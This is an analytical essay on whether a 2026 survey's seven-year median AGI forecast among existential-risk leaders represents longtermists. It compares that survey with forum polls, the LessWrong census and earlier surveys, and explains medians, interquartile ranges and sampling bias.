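# Seven-year median forecasts for human-level AI among longtermists, and how representative they are

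## What a seven-year median means and whose opinion it describes

In February 2026, 59 people who lead or shape work on existential risk gave a median date of 2033 for human-level AI, about seven years away. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Human-level AI is an umbrella term for systems that can do most or all of the work people do. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports the results, uses the term AGI (artificial general intelligence) and defines it as AI able to automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. People in the field call such a forecast a timeline.

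Longtermists, effective altruists and people who work on AI safety are overlapping but distinct groups, so the 2033 median may not describe what longtermists in general think. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, because future people matter as much as present ones, there could be an enormous number of them, and some of what we do now will affect how their lives go. Advanced AI worries many longtermists because a permanent disaster would also mean the loss of all those future lives. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways to do the most good. But effective altruists also donate to and work on global health and animal welfare, and a person can work on AI safety without having any view about the far future.

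### Who the 59 might stand for

EA has no membership roll, so its size depends on what counts as taking part. Li, McCurdy and colleagues (2026), in *CEA is growing again*, count people by their contact with the programmes of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the movement's main conferences. About 58,000 people reached the "exploring" tier in 2025, which only requires reading three pages of the introductory website or clicking a link in the newsletter. Some 10,000 were actively involved, and 4,900 were what the Centre calls "committing to impact", which mostly means they attended one of the big conferences. About 2,700 recent users of the programmes held a job that the Centre classes as high-impact. These counts are based on clicks, attendance and employment, so they don't show what anyone believes about the future.

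It is hard to say how many of these people are longtermists. In *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, Pedersen and Moss asked respondents whether effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration in doing good. The average answer was neutral, but it describes rather few respondents, because most answers fell into two groups, one that agreed and one that did not. The statement is also a strong one, since someone can think the long-run future is a key priority, and so be a longtermist in the ordinary sense, without thinking it is the *most* important thing. When asked to divide up EA's resources, respondents gave about 35% to longtermist causes. Those highly engaged with EA gave 38.9%, and the less engaged gave 29.7%.

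A second survey, reported in *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* (2024), found less enthusiasm for longtermism among about 250 people who spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, and about 45% disagreed. Researchers who work on the larger EA Survey objected in the comments that the most engaged members in their own data favour longtermist causes, and that the community is more divided than lukewarm. The two teams had worded their questions differently and did not fully resolve the disagreement. On either reading, the views of effective altruists can't be assumed to match those of longtermists.

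People who work on AI safety, meaning research and policy to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophe, are a much smaller group. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the field at roughly 1,100 full-time posts, 600 of them technical, up from about 400 in 2022. These people overlap a good deal with longtermists, but the two groups are not the same. Longtermism is one reason to take such a job, but anyone who expects dangerous AI within ten years can want to prevent it purely for the sake of people now alive. A reader commenting on the EA Survey results made this point and asked whether AI risk is a longtermist cause at all. The survey's team answered that respondents who rated AI safety highly gave almost twice as large a share of resources to longtermist causes.

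Leaders of organisations are a small part of that field, and may well hold different views from their own staff. Even fewer people publish forecasts, among them Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which published the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. Forecasters like these get quoted because they have written down a number, which most longtermists have not.

The 59 answers came from guests at one invitation-only gathering, so the sample's size matters less than how people came to attend. A random sample of 59 would be enough for a fair idea of any of these groups.

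### What a median of medians leaves out

An individual median is the year by which one person gives a 50% chance of human-level AI. Someone whose individual median is 2033 thinks it is as likely to come after that year as by then, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2033. The group median is the middle value when everyone's individual medians are put in order. The interquartile range covers the middle half of those values, and the mean is their ordinary average.

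None of these numbers records how unsure each person is. Suppose that five invented forecasters give the following answers.

| Forecaster | Individual median | Chance by end of 2030 | Chance by end of 2040 | Chance by end of 2060 | Chance of never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2031 | 45% | 70% | 85% | 5% |
| B | 2032 | 40% | 65% | 80% | 10% |
| C | 2033 | 30% | 65% | 80% | 5% |
| D | 2034 | 25% | 60% | 80% | 10% |
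| E | 2036 | 20% | 55% | 75% | 10% |
| Average of the five | 2033.2 | 32% | 63% | 80% | 8% |

The group median is 2033, and the interquartile range of the individual medians runs from 2032 to 2034. The forecasters' medians are close together, but each forecaster is quite uncertain about when human-level AI will arrive. Every one of them gives at least a 20% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030, and at least a 15% chance that it will not have arrived by the end of 2060.

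The bottom row is the result of averaging the probabilities instead of the dates, which gives a pooled distribution, a single set of chances for the whole group. It passes 25% before the end of 2030 and reaches 75% after 2040, so its middle half spans more than ten years, compared with two years for the middle half of the individual medians. It reaches 90% after 2060.

In the reverse case, five people are each certain of the exact year but name 2027, 2029, 2033, 2060 and 2090. Their group median is also 2033, and the interquartile range of 31 years comes entirely from their disagreement.

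The February 2026 survey's interquartile range of 2031 to 2036 measures how far its 59 respondents disagreed about the date by which AGI had even odds of arriving, so it does not imply a 50% chance that AGI arrives between those years. One commenter thought the survey understated the uncertainty about timelines, and pointed to the very broad forecasts for superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) that Kokotajlo and Lifland had given in January 2026. Kokotajlo's ran from 2027 at the 10% point to 2195 at the 90% point, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Another commenter correctly replied that each of those forecasts described one person's beliefs, while the survey had collected many people's medians.

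AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting both the uncertainty in the pooled distribution and the range of disagreement between respondents. If there is room for only one short statement, it recommends giving two points on the distribution, such as the years by which the chance reaches 20% and 80%, instead of only the 50% year, as most headlines about timelines do.

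### Means, modes and "never"

When someone speaks of "a two-year timeline", it is natural to assume that they mean the average of their expectations. That can't be right for anyone who gives some chance that AGI will never come, whether because a catastrophe gets there first or because governments ban it for good. Take forecaster C, with a 5% chance of "never", and say that C's average date in the cases where AGI does arrive is 2045. The overall average is then

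0.95 × 2045 + 0.05 × ∞ = ∞

and it stays infinite however small the 5% becomes. The other option is to say that "never" has no date, in which case the average is undefined. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?*, a short forum note, makes this argument and concludes that people usually mean the median. It suggests that they also mention any real chance of "never". One could average over only the cases where AGI arrives, but that answers a different question, and it makes a sceptic who thinks arrival unlikely look the same as a believer.

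A person has a median year as long as they give "never" less than a 50% chance. A group can have a median year even when some of its members don't, since those members can be ranked last. If D and E both became convinced that AGI was impossible, the group median would still be 2033. This makes the group median robust, but it also means that it can miss a large change in opinion. A mean of individual medians is much more sensitive. If E alone moved from 2036 to 2100, the mean would rise from 2033 to 2046.

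Some people have a third number in mind, the mode, which is the single most likely year. Timelines usually have a long tail of late dates, so the mode tends to be earlier than the median. In January 2026 the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* said that several newspapers had compared the group's old modal year with a newer median, so part of the delay they reported came only from the change of statistic.

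### Seven years from when?

"Seven years" is 2033 minus 2026, so it goes out of date. The AI Futures Project counts a bare year as its midpoint, which puts the median forecast closer to seven and a half years away when the 59 respondents answered. By December 2026, the same forecast was about six and a half years away.

When a forecaster changes their mind, the forecast date and the time remaining can move in opposite directions. In August 2021, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029, about eight years away. In January 2026, it was December 2030, about five years away. His timeline could be described as longer because the date moved later, or as shorter because less time remained, so a report that gives only one of the two numbers will mislead some readers. Medians can also change substantially within months. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for a narrower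 milestone, AI that can replace a company's human software engineers, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028 in a single quarter.

Past predictions give another reason to be wary of forecasts stated as a number of years away. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a "moving horizon" in which forecasters tended to put AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever they were asked. The finding rests on limited data. But if a group always says "twenty years", the number reflects the group's habit more than anything about AI, and readers can detect this only by comparing the predicted calendar dates over time.

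### Alarm without numbers

On 19 April 2022, Gaensbauer (2022) posted *What are the numbers in mind for the super-short AGI timelines* on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's main discussion site, to ask what dates lay behind a growing alarm about AI. Gaensbauer had the impression that several hundred longtermists had come to expect smarter-than-human AI much sooner than before. But the dozens of opinions Gaensbauer had read almost never included numbers, so it was unclear whether people meant 10 to 20 years, 5 to 10, or even 2 or 3.

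The main answer, posted the next day, was a list of existing forecasts. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions, the median was 2045 for general AI and 2032, 13 years earlier, for a "weakly general" version. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a 50% chance by 2030, and his co-founder Demis Hassabis said 10 to 20 years. The list also included odds from two well-known AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The list was helpful, but none of its forecasts came from a survey of longtermists. In a follow-up, a commenter questioned how confidently one could infer longtermists' own timelines from a forecasting site or a few prominent experts.

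Even insiders' impressions are a poor substitute for a survey. In the 2024 surveys of effective altruists and alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend), most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years. They wrongly predicted that their colleagues did. If specialists misjudge what their own small field expects, neither an outsider's nor a longtermist's impression of what longtermists believe deserves much weight.

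The February 2026 median is therefore useful, but other samples of longtermists are needed to tell whether the 59 people it covers represent longtermists generally, including the many who hold no leadership role and have never published a forecast. Longtermists are also only one group among many with informed opinions. To tell whether the median represents informed opinion at large, a fair comparison would be with AI researchers in general, or with a mixed panel like the one in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which includes AI scientists, people from industry, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records.

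A seven-year median could represent longtermists well without representing wider expert opinion. A funder checking whether longtermist organisations are planning around what longtermists believe only needs to know how well it represents longtermists. A government deciding how soon to prepare needs to know what other experts think, and AI researchers have given later dates. Sarma and colleagues give 2047 as the median in the most recent large survey of them, although it dates from 2023 and used a more demanding definition.

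## The 2026 survey of existential-risk leaders

The 2033 median comes from a survey of 59 guests, completed before the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small, invitation-only event that the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs for leaders of work on existential risk. The organiser OllieRodriguez ran the survey partly because of disagreements about how people in AI safety were dividing up money and effort. Much of it therefore dealt with priorities, but it also included questions about AGI dates and risk.

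An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote most of the published report. The organisers checked its claims by hand and found no errors, and the figures for AGI dates are at least consistent with each other.

The results cover only attendees who agreed to share their answers publicly, and the organisers acknowledge in a footnote that this adds to the bias from who attended. They did not publish how many people attended or how many answered but withheld consent, so outsiders can't calculate a response rate. For comparison, *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* was sent in late 2022 to 229 people thought to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 (47%) responded.

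### What counted as AGI

Respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of being developed. The organisers defined AGI as an AI system, or a collection of systems, that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. A role counts as fully automatable if people could build machines that do it better and at lower cost than human workers. The definition ends with the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

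Under that last instruction, AGI could exist while firms were still deciding whether to buy it, or while the law still required a human doctor to sign prescriptions. So the 2033 median is not a forecast that nine in ten workers will have lost their jobs by then. One respondent remarked that many of the arguments for slower timelines are really about how long new capabilities take to spread through the economy, which the question leaves out. The list of jobs is also fixed at 2025, so new kinds of work that people invent later don't count.

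The definition is demanding in that it includes physical work, which several respondents said had pushed their dates later. One thought that more than 10% of roles are manual or need a human-like body, and gave construction workers, barbers and restaurant servers as examples. If that is right, software alone can't meet the definition. Another respondent expected robots to be the limiting factor, and would have given a date one to three years earlier for computer jobs only. If everybody made the same adjustment, the median for computer work would be between 2030 and 2032. But that is one person's adjustment, and we don't know how many of the others would have made it.

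The definition is also unclear about whether the system must already exist. Its first sentence describes a system that *can* do the work, which suggests that it must, but the second requires only that machines *could be built*. Someone who expects very capable software in 2030 and good robots in 2034 could reasonably give either year. The organisers also didn't tell respondents to assume that progress continues without a catastrophe or a government ban. Respondents who took those possibilities seriously should have given later dates than those who set them aside, and the published figures don't separate the two groups.

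### The answers

An optional second question asked for the year by which respondents saw a 25% chance of AGI.

| | Year of 50% chance | Year of 25% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 59 | 48 |
| Median | 2033 | 2030 |
| Mean | 2034.3 | 2030.0 |
| Interquartile range | 2031–2036 | 2028–2031 |
| Full range | 2027–2045 | 2026–2040 |

For the 50% date, 22% of respondents gave 2030 or earlier and 73% gave 2035 or earlier, which in a group of 59 means 13 and 43 people. So 30 people, about half the group, chose a year from 2031 to 2035, and 16 chose a later one. The mean is about a year later than the median because the late answers are further from the middle than the early ones. The latest answer was 2045, and the published range does not include "never".

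These dates fit reasonably well with AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, in which most of the alignment researchers surveyed in 2024 did not expect AGI by 2029. Most of the summit's respondents also didn't think AGI was more likely than not by then.

Half of those who gave a 25% date saw at least a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2030, four years after the survey. Eleven people didn't give one, so the two columns describe slightly different groups.

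The organisers did not ask for a 75% or 90% date, which I think is the survey's main gap as a measure of timelines.

The results describe only the earlier half of respondents' expectations. Two people who both give 25% by 2030 and 50% by 2033 would make very different plans if one gave 90% by 2040 and the other by 2100.

Respondents also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. Respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, which means that differences in dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 respondents, a standard 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so there could be almost no link.

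Respondents' dates were more clearly related to their views on spending. Those who gave 2032 or earlier leaned towards spending more on preventing takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards spending less. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards spending less, but inviting a few more people with short timelines might well have reversed that.

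### Could chance or absent guests have moved the median?

Fifty-nine sounds like a small number, but it is enough to pin down a median fairly well. Suppose the 59 were a random sample from a much larger group whose true median is *m*. Each respondent then has an even chance of falling below *m*, so the number who do so behaves like the number of heads, *B*, in 59 coin tosses. On average there are 29.5 heads, with a standard deviation of √59 / 2, or about 3.8. The chance of 21 heads or fewer is just under 2%, and so is the chance of 38 or more. Put the answers in order from earliest to latest, and

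P(22nd answer ≤ *m* ≤ 38th answer) = 1 − 2 × P(*B* ≤ 21) ≈ 0.96

The organisers did not publish the 22nd and 38th answers, which mark the ends of the 95% interval, but the published percentages narrow them down. Thirteen people gave 2030 or earlier, so the 22nd answer is 2031 at the earliest. Forty-three gave 2035 or earlier, so the 38th is 2035 at the latest. The interval therefore lies between 2031 and 2035, within the interquartile range of 2031 to 2036, and sampling error probably shifted the median by no more than two years in either direction.

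This calculation assumes random sampling, but the sample was not random. The organisers chose whom to invite, and the guests chose whether to come, answer and let others see their answers. The interval shows that the sample is large enough, but not whether it is representative.

A worst-case calculation can limit how much the missing answers matter without assuming that they are missing at random. If *k* missing guests had all given later dates than the 59 respondents, adding them would move the median to the answer in position (60 + *k*) / 2. Since 43 people gave 2035 or earlier and the upper quartile is 2036, the 44th and 45th answers are both 2036. It would therefore take 28 such guests to move the median to 2036, and at least 31 to move it later. If the missing guests had instead all given earlier dates than the respondents, it would take 34 of them to bring the median down to 2030.

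There may easily have been that many missing guests. CEA's *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the announcement of an earlier summit in the series, gives a planned attendance of about 160. If the 2026 event was the same size, the published results leave out about 101 people. But not all of them would have held late dates, and each early date offsets a late one. For the median of all 160 to pass 2036, at least 66 of the 101, about two thirds, would have needed dates later than 2036. At most 14 of the 59 respondents, less than a quarter, gave dates that late.

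A difference that large between guests at the same event seems unlikely. Sceptics may have been less willing to answer a question about AGI, but employees of AI companies, some of whom expect AGI very soon, also had reason not to share their answers. The 2033 median is probably a fair summary of what the summit's guests thought, but it is much less clear whom the guests represent.

### Objections to the guest list

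The sharpest criticism came from a commenter on the published results, who wrote that the organisers had selected heavily for agreement with the outlook of a particular circle, based at workplaces such as Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The commenter estimated that this circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The commenter objected to the whole procedure, in which the organisers invite people partly for sharing a set of ideas, give them memos by some of the most central people in the circle, poll them, and present the results as what leaders in the field believe.

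OllieRodriguez agreed that the point about selection was fair for an event focused on existential risk, but thought the critic had exaggerated the effect of the memos. The organisers recommended some memos at first but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some of the recommended ones did less well than others. Many guests would already have had views on these questions. Many had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, although the organiser did not have complete data on this.

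The objection about memos is stronger for the survey's questions about priorities than for its AGI dates. The memos argued for more attention to people using AI to seize power, and the critic worried that they had led respondents to ask for more work on that problem. Such a memo gives readers little reason to move an AGI date from 2040 to 2033. The selection of guests is a more serious problem for the dates, because people who share workplaces and friends tend to hear the same arguments about timelines. Their 59 answers may therefore reflect considerably fewer than 59 independent judgments.

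A second commenter thought that the organiser had missed the first critic's point. The trouble was not that an event about existential risk had invited people worried about existential risk. Several other schools of thought share that worry and don't belong to the circle in question. The commenter listed five:

- people around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity
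- the PauseAI movement, which campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI
- academic machine-learning researchers
- people who study the dangers that arise from many AI systems and institutions interacting
- people around the AI company Anthropic

Someone who had attended replied that about two and a half of the five were "decently" represented, without claiming that this was enough.

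It is hard to say whether including the missing schools would have moved the median earlier or later. Academic machine-learning researchers would probably have pushed it later, given the dates their field reports in large surveys, while people at a company trying to build such systems might well have pushed it earlier. These shifts could partly cancel out, in which case leaving the schools out would mainly make the group look more united than the field is. An interquartile range of five years is narrow for a question this uncertain, and inviting people from all five schools would probably have widened it.

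The second commenter was more concerned about seniority. The commenter thought that each school has only a few real thought leaders, and that any gathering as large as the summit mixes these leaders' answers with those of much less influential people. The commenter would rather have known whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics of the consensus from each school, and guessed that the summit would do only moderately well by that standard. This objection conflicts with the first, since a survey limited to a few leading thinkers would be even less representative of everyone else. Which objection matters more depends on whether a reader wants the opinions of the most influential people or those of the profession.

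Other commenters argued more generally that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to become AI safety leaders at all. The survey data can't be used to measure this effect, because they don't include people who stayed out of the field for that reason. Another reader put little weight on the views of anonymous AI safety experts. CEA was more open in 2023, when it published the names of most of the people invited to answer a similar survey.

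### Earlier surveys of leaders

The 2023 summit gives some evidence of how CEA chooses guests for such events. According to CEA, a committee of eight advisers chose some of the 2023 guests for their work and for how helpful they might be to others. The organisers also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who were less well known in other parts of the community. This should have widened the guest list somewhat, though the recommendations still came from people the organisers already knew. CEA stressed that it wanted a mix of people who work directly on the risks and people who support them, for example by making grants, rather than a gathering of those doing the most valuable work. If the 2026 guests were chosen in a similar way, "leaders and key thinkers" is a rather generous description of them. The 2023 announcement mentions no survey of AGI dates.

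CEA's Meta Coordination Forum, a smaller meeting for people who run the organisations behind effective altruism, has surveyed its guests more than once, but none of the published questions was about the date AGI would arrive. In 2023, 41 of the 45 people invited to take the survey did so, an unusually high response rate. The question closest to timelines was how far the case for building the EA community depends on a significant chance of "long" timelines, meaning later than 2040. Respondents could answer it without saying how likely they thought such timelines were.

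In a separate survey for the same meeting, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts whether the field should "sprint", spending its resources quickly because the next year or two offered unusual influence over AI safety. Nineteen replied. About eight preferred a steadier pace because they expected the opportunities to last another five to ten years. Four or five thought the next one or two years were especially important for the field as a whole, and about five thought the next few months were especially important for policy. The reasons for sprinting included short timelines, but also an upcoming American election and a British government summit on AI, so the answers can't be converted into forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

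Justen and colleagues advised readers to treat the results as the opinions of AI safety experts whom long-serving CEA staff know well, not of the whole field. Base later ran the 2026 survey under the name OllieRodriguez, and the same description would fit the 2026 results fairly well if "experts" were changed to "leaders".

Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* doesn't help with dates either. In it, 25 forum guests said how the movement should divide its resources and how fast it should spend them. On average, they wanted 26.8% of resources to go to work on AI and about 12% of the money to be spent each year. A person's timeline should influence both answers, but so should many other things. Some respondents also said they felt rushed, with 30 minutes for a long list of hard questions. *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, an earlier survey whose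 recipients included MIRI's research team, covered the size of the risk but not when AGI would come.

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) did ask for dates. It reports 35 responses collected in January 2011 at a machine intelligence conference held by the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that did much to establish the study of existential risk. The survey asked for the years by which participants saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AI that could replace humans in "virtually all cognitive tasks", assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. The medians were 2028, 2050 and 2150. For the 50% date, the middle half of the answers ran from 2040 to 2080. Two respondents implied that such AI would never be possible.

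The field barely existed in 2011, and the participants in that year's poll were not quite its leaders. They included philosophers, computer scientists and AI researchers, and most had already thought about the subject a good deal. Sandberg and Bostrom called them self-selected and noted that some had come in groups whose members probably held similar views. In a later summary of the poll, *FHI Winter Intelligence Survey*, AI Impacts judged that the participants probably expected AI sooner than comparable experts did, since a conference about AI's effects attracts people who expect those effects soon.

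AI Impacts also took the 41% response rate as a limit on the bias from people who didn't answer, which seems too generous. About 50 people returned no form. By the same worst-case calculation as before, if just 18 of them had answered with very late dates, the median would have moved from 2050 to 2080.

Between the two polls, the median moved 17 years earlier, and the time remaining fell from 39 years to seven. The definitions can't explain this, because the 2011 version covered only cognitive work and should, if anything, have produced earlier dates. The range containing the middle half of the answers also narrowed, from 40 years to five. The enormous improvement in AI between the polls surely explains much of the change, but the polls also reached different kinds of people. The mixed academic audience of 2011 and the existential-risk professionals of 2026 might have disagreed about the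 date even if polled at the same time.

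## Open polls on the EA Forum and LessWrong

Any user could vote in the EA Forum's timeline polls, whereas the summit's organisers chose their guests. The most informative of these polls is Denkenberger's *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* (2025), which ran in late 2025, a few months before the leaders' survey. Its median date for AGI was 2035, two years later than the leaders' 2033. About 15% of voters chose 2030 or earlier, compared with 22% of the summit's respondents.

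Denkenberger compared the result with LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where the median forecast for AGI was 2030, five years earlier than on the EA Forum. The two figures are hard to compare because the LessWrong one comes from a census that began in December 2023, and its respondents typed in a year, while the forum's voters moved a marker along a slider.

| | EA Forum, late 2025 | LessWrong, December 2023 | LessWrong, December 2024 |
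|---|---|---|---|
| AGI: median | 2035 | 2030 | no figure |
| AGI: middle half of answers | not published | 2026–2035 | no figure |
| AGI: number of answers | not published | 425 | no figure |
| Singularity: median | 2038.5 | 2040 | 2040 |
| Singularity: middle half of answers | not published | 2033–2060 | 2032–2060 |
| Singularity: number of answers | not published | 397 | 201 |

### What the forum's voters were answering

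For AGI, Denkenberger used the LessWrong census's wording to ask when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that human experts do now. This definition excludes physical work and doesn't specify how many of those tasks AI must manage or at what cost. It should be easier to satisfy than the leaders' definition, which includes the work of barbers and builders, yet the forum's voters gave a later date. If both groups had used the same definition, their forecasts might well have differed by more than two years.

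The second question was about the singularity, a loose term for the point at which AI transforms the world. Denkenberger mentioned several meanings, such as a time beyond which nobody can predict events or a period of explosive economic growth, and didn't choose between them. The third question was when the world would "get crazy", which voters could define as they wished. Denkenberger's suggestions ranged from unemployment above 20% in most countries to AI disrupting the voter's own plans. The median for "crazy" was also 2035, but that date is hard to use because the term is so vague.

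Subtracting one group median from another can also mislead. The voters' median dates for AGI and for the start of a crazy world both round to 2035, with AGI about a year earlier. When Denkenberger matched each person's two answers, the gap was about three years. Denkenberger expected the opposite order, with a crazy world in 2029 and AGI six years later, partly because of economic modelling in which growth passes 10% a year well before AI can do all work.

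### How the slider shaped the dates

The slider's 21 positions covered every year from 2026 to 2030, then 2032, 2035, 2037 and 2040, and after that mostly wider steps out to 2300, "later" and "never". Someone whose median was 2033, like the typical summit guest, had to choose between 2032 and 2035. Denkenberger estimated that the AGI median would have been about 2034 on a continuous scale, so rounding may explain half of the difference from the leaders. The median of 2038.5 is halfway between 2037 and 2040, presumably because the two middle votes were for those years.

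The slider's midpoint was 2050, and voters with no firm view may have drifted towards it, which would have made the forecasts later. The slider also had a separate position for each of the next five years, which could have led voters to focus on those years. Nobody tested which effect was stronger.

The software also did not show voters the year they had picked. A vote for 2029 appeared as "70% 2026" because it was seven of the ten steps from the centre to the 2026 end. One reader had to ask Denkenberger what such a vote meant, and another commented "2033" without saying which of the three events it referred to. Some people may have put their markers in the wrong place without noticing.

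Votes were also public, so later voters could see who had voted where before answering. Denkenberger's comments explained the poll-setter's own votes, including one for AGI in 2035, which was also the eventual median. The match may well be a coincidence, but visible votes can influence later ones. The summit's survey avoided this by collecting answers privately.

Denkenberger did not report how many people voted. A companion poll, *Polls on De/Accelerating AI* (Denkenberger, 2025), received 39 votes on its main question, which was whether the world should speed up or slow down AI. Some questions in a third poll, about AI catastrophe, received fewer than ten. If the timelines poll had about 40 voters, the 15% who chose 2030 or earlier were about six people. Even for a random sample of that size, a 95% interval for the median would run from the 14th to the 27th ranked answer, which is probably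 too wide to tell a true median of 2033 from one of 2035.

### Agreeing on what AGI means

An earlier forum poll shows how much the definition can matter. In April 2025, *Three polls* (Tremlett, 2025) asked users how far they agreed that AGI by 2028 was more likely than not. For a definition, it pointed to a Metaculus question on "weakly general" AI, whose tests include a school mathematics exam and an old Atari game. Roughly 60 people voted. Tremlett doubted that a slider was a good way to map out a forecast and offered the question as a "temperature check".

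One voter put the chance of AGI by 2028 at about 40% and wasn't sure where to place that on the slider. A chance below 50% arguably meant complete disagreement, but 40% is not far below, so the voter chose weak disagreement. Asked about the Metaculus criteria, the voter admitted to not having read the post and to having had in mind an AI that could do nearly any intellectual task an average person can. By the Metaculus criteria, the voter thought the chance was 50% or perhaps higher. Another voter suspected that AI had already met those criteria.

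This poll can't yield a median year, because a position on the slider could indicate either a probability or strength of feeling. It came closer than Denkenberger's to identifying longtermists, because the same page had a slider on whether consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, should accept that the most important thing about what we do now is its effect on the far future. Many of the same people voted on both, so one could in principle compare the timelines of those who agreed and those who didn't, but Tremlett's post doesn't include this comparison.

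A 2022 poll on the EA Forum's *AI forecasting* page is no help with dates either. In it, Eli Lifland asked how likely an existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of several periods, but not when voters expected it to arrive. To get an overall risk from such answers, one needs a timeline as well:

P(catastrophe) = Σ P(AGI arrives in period *t*) × P(catastrophe | AGI arrives in period *t*)

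Lifland's own odds for the two parts came to 50.45%, almost exactly the 50% Lifland had started from. The community's answers cover only the second part. Such polls also have little control over who votes. The EA Forum and LessWrong displayed the same underlying poll, and one user who didn't realise this voted twice.

### Sceptics who can't name a year

One forum user wrote that they could not answer Denkenberger's polls. They put the chance of AGI by the end of 2035 at much less than 1 in 10,000, but had no idea what median year to name. To illustrate this, they drew a random number between 1 and 275, the poll's span in years, and got 133, which would put AGI in 2158. A second draw gave 2083. They saw no reason to think a considered guess would be more accurate than either.

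The commenter reasoned that we can't say how hard AGI will be to build because we don't yet have the correct theory of intelligence. AGI is close if present neural networks only need to be a thousand times larger, but it is probably far away if it depends on the fine structure of the human brain. The commenter also cited the physicist David Deutsch, who argues that nobody can predict the content of future scientific knowledge, because predicting it would mean already having it.

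Deutsch's point is about what people will discover, and one can estimate when a discovery is likely without knowing what it will be. The commenter did so by confidently all but ruling out the next ten years, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the timing is unknowable.

Still, the format has a real flaw. The commenter couldn't name a year but plainly belonged in the later half of the answers, and if such people abstain, the median comes out too early. Suppose 40 people voted and ten more were sure only that AGI would come long after 2035. Including those ten would move the median from between the 20th and 21st answers to between the 25th and 26th. An option such as "after 2050, but I can't say when" would have let them take part.

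Other doubters did vote, including one who thought 25 years was about right, "but with huge uncertainty". Another, who claimed no expertise, doubted that language models would lead to AGI and thought a frightening incident might provoke a political backlash and delay its arrival by about ten years.

### The LessWrong census

LessWrong's users have run a census most years since 2009, with participation ranging from 61 people in 2020 to 3,083 in 2016. The 2023 census, which supplied Denkenberger's comparison, drew 558 responses in 32 days. On the AGI question, 31 of the 425 answers named 2023 or an earlier year. The organiser, who writes as Screwtape, conceded that people who thought AI had already reached this level had a point, because the question didn't specify *all* expert tasks. Removing those answers left the median at 2030.

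That median was between six and seven years away when people gave it, so LessWrong's users had close to a seven-year timeline two years before the summit's leaders did. If they had kept the same date, it would have been less than five years away by the time of the EA Forum poll, but it is unclear whether they did. Only 279 people took the 2024 census, and its block of traditional questions no longer included the one on expert work. The singularity question remained, and its median was still 2040, although a few answers after the year 3000 pulled the mean out to 2677.

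Screwtape opened the *2025 Unofficial LessWrong Census/Survey* (2025) in December 2025 and planned to publish an analysis in late January, but in June 2026 the newest results on LessWrong's *Surveys* page were still those for 2024. According to the *2025 Unofficial LW Community Census, Request for Comments* (2025), Screwtape started with the 2024 questions and made some changes, so the new census probably asked about the singularity again, though it may not have asked about AGI.

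Even an up-to-date LessWrong median would be only a rough guide to longtermists' forecasts. In 2023, 28% of respondents considered themselves effective altruists, 35% chose "sorta" and 37% said no. About 16% worked on AI or studied it. Keen users were also more likely to respond. In 2024, 27% of respondents had written at least one post that reached the site's front page, and Screwtape refused to believe that this was true of LessWrong users in general.

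### Who bothers to vote

Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2024* supplies no median AI timeline to compare with the forum's, although it is the obvious place to look for a better sample of effective altruists. The survey is part of an annual series, and its planned reports cover demographics, how people get involved, cause priorities, community information and geography, but not AI timelines.

The voters were volunteers, and Denkenberger suspected that people working on AI had been more likely to vote and had shorter timelines. If so, effective altruists as a whole would give a later date than 2035, and those who work on AI safety would give an earlier one. The poll didn't record voters' jobs, so this is a guess, though a plausible one. Even if everyone in the AI safety field were also active in effective altruism, they would make up about a ninth of the movement's roughly 10,000 active members.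 A poll in which a third of the voters worked on AI safety would give them about three times their share.

The leaders' date of 2033 fits the second half of Denkenberger's guess, since most of the summit's guests work on existential risk. An open poll of a broader group came within two years of the invitation-only survey, which is reassuring because it suggests that the guest list alone didn't produce the leaders' early date. But the two groups read many of the same arguments on the same websites, and effective altruists who rarely think about AI, the ones most likely to disagree, had little reason to open a poll about it.

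## Longtermist forecasters who publish their numbers

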